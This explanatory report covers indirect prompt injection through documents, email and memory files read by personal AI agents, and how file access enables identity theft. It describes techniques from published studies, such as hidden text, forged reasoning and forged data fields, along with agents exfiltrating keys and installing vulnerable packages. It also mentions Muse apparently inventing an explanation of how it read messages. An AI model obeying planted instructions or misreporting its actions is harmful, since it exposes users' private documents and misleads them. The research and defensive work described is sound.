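# Prompt injection through files read by personal AI agents, and the risk of identity theft

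## Personal agents, prompt injection and identity theft

A personal AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for one person using that person's files, apps and accounts. Prompt injection is text that makes the AI model inside such a system follow an attacker's instructions. An agent is exposed to it whenever it opens something a stranger wrote, such as a PDF from a letting agency or a calendar invitation. If the text contains instructions to find the user's passport scan and send it to an outside address, and the agent follows them, the stranger has material for identity theft, which is the use of another person's identifying information to commit fraud. Security researchers have demonstrated file theft of this kind, including against Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork in January 2026, but how often criminals do it is harder to establish.

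### The agent loop

A language model on its own can only produce text. It cannot open a file or send an email. An agent combines a model with an ordinary computer program that gives it tools for listing folders, opening files, running commands and sending messages. The model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model reads the result and writes its next request.

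Suppose someone keeps sixty household papers in one folder and asks an agent to sort them by type and year and list any bills due this month. The agent's program puts that request in the context window, the text that the model reads at each step, along with the company's standing instructions and a description of each tool. The model outputs a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, to list the folder's contents. The program runs it and adds the sixty file names to the context window. Many of the names are just numbers that a scanner assigned, so the model outputs a call to open one of the files. The program adds the text of that document, a gas bill, to the context window. The model then makes calls to create a folder for gas bills and move the file into it. After a couple of hundred more calls, the model writes a closing message instead of another tool call, and the loop stops.

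The user wrote one sentence and the model chose every step after it, which is the appeal of a personal agent. But the model's context window contained both the user's request and the text of the gas bill.

The example is close to what companies advertise. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* includes uses such as sorting a Downloads folder of several hundred files and turning a folder of receipts into an expense report. For bigger jobs, Claude, the model in Cowork, plans the work, splits it into subtasks and may run several sub-agents in parallel.

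The surrounding program can also require a check before a tool call runs. Cowork has a manual mode, in which the user approves each action, though few people would want to do this for a task with many steps, such as sorting a large folder. In its automatic mode, Claude reviews each action for signs of data theft or prompt injection and blocks what it judges unsafe. A third mode skips these checks. In the newest version, Anthropic makes the automatic mode the default on individual plans.

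### Where the agents run

The agents in use in late 2026 differ a good deal in where the loop runs and how a user's files get to it.

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. The user connects it to a language model, usually one hosted by a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and gives it instructions through a messaging app. Like other programs on that computer, it can open any file the user can open unless the user restricts it.

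Claude Cowork also started on the desktop, and many outdated descriptions still place it there. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, sessions now run on the company's servers by default. On the Pro and Max plans, which individuals buy, the only tasks that still run locally are those a user started on the device before October 6, 2026. Cloud sessions can still access local files through the Claude Desktop app, which must be open on the user's computer, but only in folders the user has connected. The file's contents then go to Anthropic's servers for processing. Scheduled tasks that a user creates in the cloud cannot use local folders at all, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*.

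Microsoft's Copilot Cowork works inside an employer's cloud. It draws mainly on the mail, calendars and documents that the organisation keeps in Microsoft 365, including whatever colleagues and outside partners have shared with the employee, and much less on files stored on the employee's own disk.

Each of OpenAI's dots has its own cloud computer and a browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after the user closes the chat (Keverenge, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, 2026). OpenAI launched dots for its more expensive plans on September 29, 2026, and extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2 (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). In the company's examples, a dot spots an unexpected rise in the internet bill, or notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago has dropped in price and prepares a refund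 request. To do either, it needs access to some record of the bill or the purchase.

Meta's Muse, which came out three weeks before dots, belongs in the same group. *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a dedicated virtual machine in the cloud (a simulated computer, isolated from others on the same hardware) that holds the agent and the data and credentials for every service the user connects. People talk to it in its own app or in WhatsApp. It is free for most uses, and Meta was rolling it out in the United States at its September launch.

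Running an agent on a separate cloud computer protects the user's laptop, because a bad command damages a disposable machine instead. It does much less to protect the user's personal documents. Someone who once emailed payslips and a passport scan to a mortgage broker still has them in the sent folder, and an agent with access to the mailbox can read them there without access to the laptop. Anthropic acknowledges that isolation in Cowork likewise doesn't change what Claude can read or do through the access a user has granted.

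Good figures on the use of personal agents are scarce. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (September 2026) says that the coding agent Codex and ChatGPT for Work together reach "millions of people". That gives a rough order of magnitude for agents that handle files, but it doesn't separate programmers from other users and it predates dots. It therefore doesn't show how many people have given an agent access to their private papers.

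CBS News interviewed Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, for *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data* in October 2026. Kovetz would love a personal agent's help but does not trust Muse or dots with email accounts, banking details or health records. Kovetz worries that an agent might exceed its instructions on its own, and that outsiders might take advantage of it. Outsiders can do this through prompt injection.

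### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. As he explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the name alludes to SQL injection, an attack on websites. A careless site pastes whatever a visitor types into a form directly into its database commands, so a visitor who enters part of a command instead of a surname can get the database to run it. Both attacks come from mixing trusted and untrusted text. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately. Nobody has found an equally reliable defense for language models, which take in everything as one sequence.

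In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model. A visitor to a shop's website, for example, might get its chatbot to ignore its rules and promise a discount. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in a web page, email or document and waits for someone else's AI system to read it. The harm falls on the user, who asked for something innocent and may never see the planted text. Willison complains that many people now take "prompt injection" to mean only tricking a model directly. (Getting past a model's own safety training is usually called jailbreaking.) Indirect injection is the kind that matters for a personal agent, because the person typing is the user, who has no reason to steal from themselves.

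The term "indirect prompt injection" comes from *Not what you've signed up for*, a February 2023 paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues that described the attack as a general problem for software built on language models. They tested it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page a user had open, and showed that hidden text in a page could make the chatbot try to trick the user into revealing personal details. The chatbot had to ask for these details because it had no access to the user's files, whereas a personal agent with file access can look for them there.

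Willison treats prompt injection as a design flaw. Models cannot reliably distinguish instructions by their source, so a safe system must limit what any instruction can achieve. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) presents it as social engineering, similar to a phishing email but aimed at the model. On that view, it makes sense to train models to resist manipulation, as one might train staff, and to expect a long effort that never fully solves the problem. The two views are compatible, and OpenAI both trains its models and limits its agents' powers. But they differ on how reassuring it is that a model resists most attacks. An employee who falls for one phishing email in a hundred is doing well, whereas Willison considers the 95% detection rate that vendors advertise for their filters a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep trying.

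OpenAI illustrates the harm with a user who asks an agent to answer the overnight email. One message comes from an attacker, and its text misleads the model into looking for bank statements and sharing them. The user had given the agent access to the mailbox so it could write replies, but that access also covered the statements stored there.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's name for the conditions that make such a theft possible is the "lethal trifecta". It is a combination of three capabilities in one agent:

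- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which text or images under an attacker's control can reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

An agent that sorts household papers has access to private data by design. It is also exposed to untrusted content as soon as the folder contains a file from somebody else, and most household papers are from somebody else. People tend to underestimate the third capability, outward communication, which does not require an email tool. If an agent can load a web address, it can put stolen text in the address, and whoever runs the server can read it in the logs. Willison points out that loading an image or showing the user a link to click can also send data out. A mailbox with permission to send gives an agent all three capabilities, because strangers can write to it,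 private papers accumulate in it, and the agent can send mail from it.

By June 2025 Willison had listed seventeen AI products and features in which the combination had proved exploitable, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot, including Slack, Google's Bard and Anthropic's iPhone app. Researchers reported these cases, so they are evidence that the flaw is common but little evidence of how often criminals exploit it. Vendors fixed almost all of the cases promptly, usually by closing the particular route by which data could leave. The models still followed instructions they found in content, but they could no longer send the results out by that route.

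That kind of repair depends on one vendor controlling the whole product. In 2025 Willison worried most about people who assemble their own set of tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting outside tools to a model. One tool reads private files, another reads the web, a third can send data out, and no single supplier can notice the combination. He advised these users to avoid combining all three. That advice is hard to follow with a personal agent, because people buy one for the combination. An assistant that pays bills has to read the bills and reach the biller. Meta's Muse keeps all three capabilities but adds a second agent, the Sentinel, which runs apart from Muse on the same machine. Meta promises that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval.

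The trifecta identifies whether theft is possible but doesn't measure how likely it is. Attacks may succeed far more often against one agent than another, even when both meet its three conditions. It also covers only theft. An agent that can't communicate outward could still delete a folder by following an instruction in a document.

### Identity theft

Stealing a file becomes identity theft when someone uses its contents to impersonate the victim. What they can do depends on which documents they have.

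The most direct form of identity theft is taking over the victim's existing accounts. The thief spends from the victim's bank account or card, or gets into an email, phone or shopping account and locks the owner out. Sometimes a password or card number is enough. In other cases, the thief calls the company, uses a bank statement and date of birth to answer the security questions, and has the account details changed.

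In new-account fraud, the thief takes out a credit card, loan or phone contract in the victim's name. To do this, the thief needs the details lenders use to verify an applicant's identity: full name, address, date of birth, a government number such as the US Social Security number, and often an image of an identity document. The victim may have no dealings with the lender, and so may learn of the debt only when a collector writes or a bank rejects the victim's own application.

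In tax or benefit fraud, the thief uses the victim's name to take money from the state, either by filing a tax return and collecting the refund or by claiming unemployment or other benefits. The victim often finds out when the tax office rejects their real return as a duplicate.

Rarer forms of identity theft include getting medical treatment on another person's insurance and giving another person's name to the police. The main forms all use information that people keep because institutions keep asking for it. A folder of household papers might hold a bank statement, a passport scan, a utility bill that proves an address, and last year's tax return with a government number and an income on it. The victim can cancel a card or change a password within minutes, but can't change a date of birth.

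## How an instruction hidden in a file redirects an agent

The owner of a holiday cottage emails a guest the house rules as a Word document. Among the rules, the owner has typed a sentence asking that any summary end with the word "pelican", and has used Word's "hidden" format so that the sentence doesn't appear on the page. The guest opens the document without seeing the sentence, saves the file and asks a personal agent for a three-line summary.

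The model outputs a tool call to open the file. A conversion program extracts the document's text, keeping the owner's sentence but dropping the formatting that hid it. The agent's program then adds this text to the context window after the guest's request. The model's input is now a single stretch of text containing a request for a summary, some rules about bins and a sentence about how summaries should end. If the model follows that sentence as though it were part of the task, the guest gets a summary ending in "pelican" and doesn't know why.

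A thief would use the same route, but with an instruction to search the user's files instead of one to add an odd word. The result may differ, since a model that adds the word may still refuse to upload a passport scan, but every step before the model's decision is the same.

The attacker has nothing more to do after sending the file. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026), Li explains that such an attacker controls only the carrier file (the document or other item that holds the planted text), not the user's request, the model or the conversion software. The file can arrive as an email attachment, through a shared drive or from a website that offers free templates. It is a valid document and contains no malicious code for a malware scanner to detect.

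### Turning a file into text

A Word document is a ZIP archive of files written in a markup language. One holds the main text, and others hold headers, comments, styles and so on. Word combines them to determine what appears on the page. Conversion programs, usually called extractors, read the same files but produce only text, and they skip much of the processing that determines what a reader would see. Software could instead convert each page to an image for a model to process, but Li estimates that this costs roughly a hundred times as much, and most products extract text.

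PDFs have a similar problem. A PDF page is a list of drawing commands, and the format lets an author attach replacement text to anything drawn, so that screen readers and copy-and-paste work properly. The standard doesn't require the replacement to match the drawing. In an example from *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026), the page displays "SAFE" and the extractor returns "FRAUD". A filter that looks for hidden text wouldn't help, because nothing on that page is hidden. Liu and Ming tried 25 mismatches of various kinds on seven commercial AI services, and each service let between 12 and 21 of them through to the model. They planted claims rather than instructions, so their test doesn't show whether a model would obey an instruction that arrived this way.

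Whether an agent picks up text hidden in an Office file depends more on the software that extracts the text than on how capable the model is. When the extractor removes formatting, the model can't use it to tell that a sentence was hidden. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 ways of making a file's extracted text differ from its displayed page. Three Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to the much stronger Opus 4.8, received the files through the same document-reading software, and all three reported the planted content for the same 16. The Chinese model GLM 5.2 reported it for five more through its website than through its programming interface, although both advertised the same model.

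Agents have some advantage over chat assistants because they can choose how to open a file. When Li tested five kinds of misleading Office document in October 2026, Claude's chat assistant accepted the false version in 80% of trials. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted it in 24%, because it often unpacked the file and inspected its parts. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, mostly relied on standard extraction and accepted the false version in 82%. The advantage therefore depends on the agent choosing to inspect the file, since a user who asks for a quick summary has no reason to request a closer inspection.

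### Text that people cannot see

There are many ways to hide text in a document. *PhantomLint* (2025), which introduces a detector for hidden text, lists the common ones for PDFs and web pages: matching the text's colour to the background, shrinking it to almost nothing, placing it beyond the edge of the page, making it fully transparent, or marking it as content not to display. Office files can also hold text in hidden spreadsheet rows, speaker notes and image descriptions for blind readers. Metadata, such as the title and author fields, can carry text that some software passes to a model.

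All of these techniques hide text from a person looking at the page. White one-point type on a white page is invisible because of its colour and size, but an extractor that outputs only characters discards both. The model receives the same string of letters that black twelve-point type would have produced, with no sign that the text was hidden.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out in *CrackedPDFs* that a hidden sentence is often suspicious mainly because it was hidden, and conversion destroys the evidence of that. A filter that runs after conversion has to judge the sentence by its wording alone.

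Extractors reliably pass on hidden text. All nine tools that Liu and colleagues tried on Word files returned text with the "hidden" format. Li examined ten widely used extractors and found 19 places in Office files where at least one of them read something a person wouldn't see. Li then put a false claim of a security certification into the hidden text of a report and gave the report to eight chat assistants and coding agents. Five, including Gemini, Claude's chat assistant and Microsoft 365 Copilot, repeated the claim in all ten trials without mentioning anything unusual. Claude Code repeated it twice, and ChatGPT and Google's agent Antigravity never did. ChatGPT may once have been easier to fool. When GPT-4o was a current model, Park reported in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III* that ChatGPT could read and act on text with the same Word formatting.

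Discarding hidden text to stop these attacks can also remove legitimate content. In a sample of 2,229 public files, Li found hidden text in 7% of the Word documents and speaker notes in 71% of the presentations. Someone who asks an agent to summarise a talk may want those notes. Li's converter, Prism, follows the Office format's display rules and passes on only what the page would show. Text from an ordinary extractor misled three current models in every trial, but they answered correctly every time with Prism's text. Prism converts a typical Word document in a fraction of a millisecond, but slides and floating text boxes require rendering the page, which takes about twelve seconds.

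Reading the page as an image also removes most hidden text, but not necessarily all. Park showed an image that looked blank to a person but contained text GPT-4o could extract. No converter, however faithful, can remove an instruction that the attacker has left visible.

### Instructions in plain sight

A visible instruction can work even though the user might read it, because people often give files to an agent to avoid reading them. Someone who asks an agent to sort sixty household papers isn't going to check the small print on each one. The extractor also outputs the same text that the person sees, so a tool that compares the two finds no difference.

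A hidden instruction works best in a file where a reader would expect instructions anyway. Forms explain how to return them, and manuals tell the reader what to install. Users often want an agent to follow such directions ("fill this in according to the notes on page two"), so a model that ignored every instruction in every file would be useless for a lot of ordinary work. The model has to judge which instructions the user would want followed. The problem is worse with a skill file, a set of reusable instructions that a user adds to teach an agent a kind of task, because the agent is supposed to obey the whole file.

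*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a plausible setting can help an injected instruction succeed. The researchers planted instructions in files that coding agents consult for guidance. Claude Opus 4.7 never followed an instruction to write code exposing the user's private login key. But when a notes file listed installing an outdated software package with known security flaws as a normal step in setting up the project, the same model installed it in nine of ten trials. The second instruction looked more like something a programmer might have written, which may explain the difference, but the two instructions also sat in different files and asked for different things.

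Hiding an instruction keeps the user from seeing it, but a careful agent that inspects the formatting can detect the concealment and treat the text as suspicious. Visible text doesn't give the agent that clue, but a user who glances at the file may notice the instruction.

### Why models obey

Developers try to tell a model where each piece of text came from. The program around the model labels each piece in the context window as the company's standing instructions, the user's message, the model's own earlier reasoning or the output of a tool. A file's contents get the tool label. Companies train their models to follow the user and to treat tool output as information, so in principle the label on the cottage rules should stop the model from following the "pelican" instruction.

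*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) concludes that models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds. They treat a sentence that sounds like a user's request as one, even when a label says it came from a web page.

To measure this, they built "role probes", simple statistical classifiers that use a model's internal activity while it processes a word to estimate which role the model has assigned to that word. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of the labels and trained the probes to identify the label from the internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probes could only learn the effect of the labels.

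They then applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes. With correct labels, the model's reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning. It still scored 83% with all the labels removed, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's words. The writing style was enough to produce the effect that the probes had learned to associate with the label. In a larger test on four openly available models, they labelled real users' messages as tool output. The messages still scored 76–88% as user text, and never more than 20% as tool output.

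The researchers also tested whether this confusion could make an agent leak a file. They gave agents a command line and a folder containing a programmer's file of software passwords and keys, then asked them to summarise a web page. The pages were 100 Wikipedia articles, each in two versions. One version contained an invisible command, written like a user's request, to find the file and upload it to an outside server. The other contained the same command plus a paragraph of forged reasoning. In the sample run the researchers published, the user's request warned the agent not to carry out malicious commands from the page.

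Many recent models write out their thoughts before acting, and later steps build on earlier conclusions. Forged reasoning exploits this. The forged paragraph imitated the style of those thoughts and appeared to conclude that the upload was allowed. A model that mistook the paragraph for its own thinking would have no reason to reconsider the upload.

The plain command mostly failed. Agents attempted the upload on 0–2% of the pages, except for one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, which did so on 26%. With forged reasoning added, the rate rose to 56–70% for every model tested. These figures count attempts, whether or not the file left the machine. The models were OpenAI's from 2025, so the percentages shouldn't be read as current success rates. The increase is more informative because the command was the same in both versions.

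A separate test with chat requests for harmful information suggests that the style of the forgery mattered more than its argument. When the researchers had another model reword the forged reasoning in ordinary prose with the same content, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. But absurd arguments, such as that the request was fine because the user was wearing a green shirt, worked about as well as sensible ones.

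Ye and colleagues also found the connection in ordinary injections without forged reasoning. They surrounded one fixed upload command with 212 framings, some of which said the text came from the user. They placed these in ten Wikipedia pages and ran 1,000 attempts against gpt-oss-20b. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least like user text, and 70% when it rated the command most like user text. The rating still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the role claimed in each framing.

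This is good evidence that role confusion contributes to prompt injection, at least in the models Ye and colleagues could examine. They also argue that when models resist an attack, it is because they recognise a familiar kind, not because they track where text came from. The forged-reasoning results fit that explanation, because models that reliably refused a familiar kind of command followed an unfamiliar one. But the probes need access to a model's internals, so the researchers could use them only on four open models of moderate size. Even in those models the labels seem to have had some effect, since the planted commands in the Wikipedia attacks scored 51% as user text but still scored 33% as tool output. The researchers expect further training to teach models to spot forged reasoning, as it has with older tricks, but they don't expect it to fix the underlying confusion.

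### False data in place of instructions

The attacks described so far require the model to accept a new task. An attacker can also leave the task alone and corrupt the facts it depends on. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this data injection from instruction injection, in which the model mistakes an outsider's text for a command. In data injection, the model mistakes the text for information, such as the sender's address on an email, that comes from a trusted source, and then uses it to do what the user asked.

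In their email example, an agent's mail tool gives the model each message as a record with labelled fields for the sender, subject and body. The mail service fills in the sender, so the agent can reasonably rely on it. The attacker controls the body and writes text there that imitates the end of that record and the start of another from somebody the user knows, so the model appears to receive two emails.

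This wouldn't work on an ordinary program, because it follows exact rules about which punctuation marks separate fields, and the mail tool alters any such marks in the body. Language models read the structure more loosely. Choi and colleagues found that even the wrong punctuation often worked, including dollar signs in place of quotation marks. When they tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on similar records, the forged fields misled the models in 31–43% of cases.

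A user might ask a personal agent to send their accountant whatever the accountant has requested. A stranger's email could contain a forged record of the accountant asking for last year's tax return to be sent to a new address. If the agent sends it there, it has followed the user's instruction. It never received a competing instruction, so a defence that looks for one may not detect the attack.

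The researchers compared both kinds of attack on an agent running GPT-5.2 in simulated email, banking, cloud storage and other services. Without extra defences, 0.2% of the 935 instruction injections succeeded, compared with 49.1% of the 108 data injections. A prompt injection filter flagged about a third of the instruction attacks and none of the data attacks. Some of the successful attacks only made the agent give a wrong answer, so 49.1% isn't a rate of theft. But the results do show that a model's resistance to planted commands is a poor predictor of its resistance to planted facts.

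Choi and colleagues also got the attack to work on real products. They posted a product review containing an imitation of a "Read More" button, which reused the reference number of the shopping page's real "Buy Now" button. When Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, tried to read more reviews for the user, it clicked "Buy Now" instead. It had asked for permission to click, but the request didn't identify the button, so the user couldn't tell which one it would click. The attack failed against OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, because Atlas gave page elements random reference numbers that an attacker couldn't predict.

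An attacker can sometimes mislead an agent without forging a source. In one of Li's documents, a spreadsheet cell stored the number 1,000,000 but was formatted to display it in thousands, as $1,000. Seven of the eight products reported a million in at least nine of ten trials. If a bill worked this way and an agent had permission to pay it, the agent would read a different amount from the one the person had approved.

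### Instructions that load at every session

The cottage owner's sentence affects one summary. When the guest starts a new session, the document is no longer in the context window, so the instruction has no effect unless the agent opens the file again. The instruction would last much longer if it were in a file that the agent loads automatically.

Many agents keep instruction files so that the user doesn't have to explain everything again each session. Claude Code loads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of a session, and Codex loads one called AGENTS.md. These files may tell the agent to consult others, such as notes on the user's preferences or finances, and the agent can often edit them as it learns. The model has more reason to trust what is in these files than what is in a stranger's PDF, because the user is supposed to have written or approved it.

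Gadgil and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption is wrong. They created a workspace for a fictional software engineer, with folders for programming and personal finance, and planted one of three instructions in it:

- An automatically loaded file told the agent to add code to every new program that would read the user's private login key and print it on the screen.
- A file of programming preferences told it to install the outdated package.
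- A file of general behaviour rules told it to recommend an American Express card whenever the user asked about money.

The user then gave the agent an ordinary task, such as writing a search algorithm or advising on everyday spending. The researchers ran each combination ten times with two models in Claude Code and two in Codex. In a longer version, they repeated the attack after an unrelated session and checked whether the planted text was still in the files at the end.

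| Model | Added key-printing code | Installed outdated package | Recommended the card | Planted text remained after the longer test (average) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% | 73.3% |

Each figure comes from ten trials, so small differences mean little, and the columns aren't directly comparable because each instruction was in a different kind of file. Still, the stronger model from each company refused the most obviously dangerous instruction every time. Neither reliably resisted the package instruction, and GPT-5.5 recommended the card in every trial, presumably because a rule about credit cards is hard to distinguish from a real preference.

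GPT-5.2's score of zero for the package is less reassuring than it looks, because the model didn't identify the instruction as an attack. It moved the instruction into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace, and told the user to do the installation.

An attack can also leave traces that make the next attempt more likely to succeed. In the longer test, Haiku 4.5 added the key-printing code in 60% of first attempts and 100% of second ones. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the rise to the program left over from the first session. When the model saw the code in an existing file, it was less likely to treat adding it to another as suspicious.

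These results come from tests in which the files already contained the attacker's text. The researchers had also tried to make agents copy such text from outside content into their memory files, and found it difficult. A malicious PDF therefore can't simply add its text to an agent's memory, at least not with the methods they tried. An attacker's text can also arrive in the instruction files and skill files that people share online, since a user who copies one adopts everything in it. Researchers at Cisco had earlier used a malicious software package to alter Claude Code's memory files, a route that Anthropic has since closed.

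Refusing to follow a planted instruction doesn't remove it from the file. Opus 4.7 declined to expose the login key in all ten trials of the longer test, but the instruction was still in the file at the end of each one. When it noticed the planted card rule, it typically warned the user and offered to delete the lines. That is a defensible way to treat someone else's file, but it depends on the user reading the warning and acting on it. If the user overlooks the warning and later switches to a cheaper model, perhaps after reaching a usage limit, that model loads the same file and may not refuse. Both Codex models were more willing to edit the file. GPT-5.2 removed the login-key instruction in all ten trials and GPT-5.5 in eight, and in some cases they replaced it with a rule against exposing secrets.

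## What file access puts within an agent's reach

An agent that obeys a planted instruction can open only the files its program can open. If a passport scan is in a folder the program can't read, an instruction to find it fails. The damage therefore depends on how much access the agent already had, which is often more than its task needs.

### The confused deputy

Desktop operating systems assign file permissions to users. Each file has an owner and a record of who else may open it, and a program normally runs with the permissions of the user who started it. A word processor can therefore open its user's tax returns and family photos, although it only needs the letters they write. These permissions protect users of a shared computer from each other, but do little to protect a user from a program they started themselves.

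That arrangement is riskier with an agent because the text an agent reads affects what it does. When the model writes a tool call to open a file, the operating system receives a request from a program running as the user and allows it if the user could open the file. The operating system can't distinguish a request prompted by the user from one prompted by a sentence in a letting agency's PDF.

Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. Someone who lacks the program's authority gets the program to use it for them. Norm Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using an incident at a company that sold time on its computers. The company's compiler, which translated code into a form the machine could run, had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output,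 and one entered the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder. The compiler overwrote the billing records because it had permission to change that file, even though the customer did not.

Hardy's remedy was for customers to pass the compiler the right to write to a particular file, not just the file's name. The compiler would then use the customer's authority to write the customer's output and its own authority to write its statistics. This is hard to copy in an agent because the model doesn't reliably separate the user's request from the stranger's text, so it can't reliably tell whose authority to use. Which files the agent can open therefore matters a great deal.

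### From one folder to the whole disk

The narrowest common grant is a single folder, as when a user connects just one to Claude Cowork.

Macs also have a level of access between one folder and the whole disk. On top of ordinary file permissions, macOS applies privacy rules to each app that cover the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders and removable disks, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025). An app needs the user's consent to search the whole Documents folder. But when the user picks a file in the app's Open window, drags it in or double-clicks it, macOS treats that as consent and shows no prompt, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) explains.

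Permission of this kind can last longer than the user expects. In *Privacy & Security Settings Don’t Show Intent-Based Access*, Tsai, who develops Mac software, passes on a report that it persists until the user resets the Mac's privacy permissions and restarts. Tsai more often finds that macOS loses permissions it should have kept. Either way, the list in the settings isn't a complete record of what an app can open.

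Full Disk Access is a single permission that opens all of these folders and much more. In 2018 Apple put several other kinds of data behind user consent, including the mail database, message history, Safari data, cookies and backups (MacRumors, *Apple Details Upcoming Privacy and Security Protections in macOS Mojave*, 2018). Full Disk Access can't override ordinary file permissions, so if two people have separate accounts on one Mac, an agent running in one account still can't open the other person's private files.

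An agent can also end up with Full Disk Access that nobody meant to give it. Many coding agents run as command-line tools, which have no window for requesting consent, so macOS checks the permissions of the app that launched them, usually Terminal. Many people give Terminal Full Disk Access for this reason, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025). If they later start an agent from Terminal, the agent can open everything that Terminal can, even if they granted the permission years earlier for another tool.

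When the user signs in to a cloud drive and approves a connection, the agent's company receives a digital key that lets its servers make requests to the drive on the user's behalf. Some connections cover only the files the user selects, while others cover everything the user can open in the drive, including folders that relatives or colleagues have shared. The requests go between the two companies' servers, so the privacy settings on the user's laptop don't affect them.

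### Apple's notice and the dispute over Muse

On October 2, 2026, Apple posted a notice to developers titled "Updates to Full Disk Access in macOS". Apple explained that this permission largely bypasses the Mac's privacy controls so that backup apps can work. It said some developers were using the permission in ways that could expose everything on a Mac, including files, mail, messages and browsing history, without users fully understanding this. Apple expected the risk to grow as AI agents became more capable. It promised controls that would require "very explicit user action" before an app got this access, but gave no date or design. Gruber (2026) reprinted the notice in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* and noted that Apple hadn't named the developers.

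The most likely target was Meta. Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, had recently accused Muse of reading private messages on Aten's Mac. According to Reuters' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* (2026), Aten said that Full Disk Access was off. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that Muse can read Apple's Messages app only if the user turns on both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector.

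Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, tested part of Meta's defence by adding code to another Mac app that, like Muse, runs outside Apple's sandbox. When the app tried to read the Messages database directly, macOS blocked it. When it tried to reach the database by controlling Terminal, macOS displayed a prompt that Aten would have noticed. Muse's own account didn't help explain what had happened, because Reece thinks the model made up its first explanation, that it had read the messages from notifications.

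Aten's position is also less clear than the Reuters report suggests. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, reads a follow-up column as implying that Aten turned Full Disk Access on and then off, though Aten didn't say so outright. Another developer, Jeff Johnson, tried to reproduce the events and concluded that Aten must have granted the permission at some point. Johnson's conclusion seems the best explanation, since the alternative is an unknown flaw in macOS. But it doesn't settle what happened with the connector, which Aten reported declining and later finding switched on.

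Nobody has suggested that an attacker was involved, but the case matters for prompt injection because a technology columnist and the agent's maker disagreed about what the agent had permission to read. An attacker who plants an instruction can use access that the user granted by mistake or forgot about as easily as access the user intended.

An agent may also get a file's contents without opening the file. macOS 27.2 has a permission called Device Control and Data Access, which lets an app read and send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any other app, according to Apple's description quoted in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026). *Meta Muse AI Read Signal Chats Through Android and Mac Permissions* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes how Reuters found in November 2026 that Muse could read messages from the encrypted chat app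 Signal through Mac permissions and Android notifications, without connecting to Signal itself. Signal's encryption protects messages as they travel between devices, but the app has to display them in readable form.

### The design that followed

Apple released a first version of the new controls to developers on November 16, in the second beta of macOS 27.3. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, describes what happens when a user adds an app to the Full Disk Access list. The default button is now "Choose Folders". To give the app access to everything, the user has to click "Bypass System Protections", confirm each type of data separately, click again to turn the access on, and enter a password. The settings then permanently show a warning sign beside that app.

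Apple also split Device Control and Data Access into two parts. One is for assistive technology. The other lets an app control other apps, and the user can limit it to particular ones, such as Mail but not Messages.

Tsai's main complaint was that an app could not tell the system which folders it needed, so the developer had to write instructions and hope that the user followed them. The third beta seems to fix at least some of this. Pandey (2026) reports in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* that it lets apps request specific sensitive folders. The new prompts also show how many emails or messages the app could reach, according to *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access to Specific Private Folders* (Levytam, 2026). The update was still in testing in early December 2026.

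The new prompts apply only to new requests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, confirms that existing permissions stay valid, so an agent that already had Full Disk Access keeps it after the update, as does a Terminal app that received it years ago.

Tsai would also like a read-only option, so that an app couldn't damage the data it reads. That would help against an agent that deletes data by mistake, but it wouldn't stop identity theft, because a thief only needs a copy.

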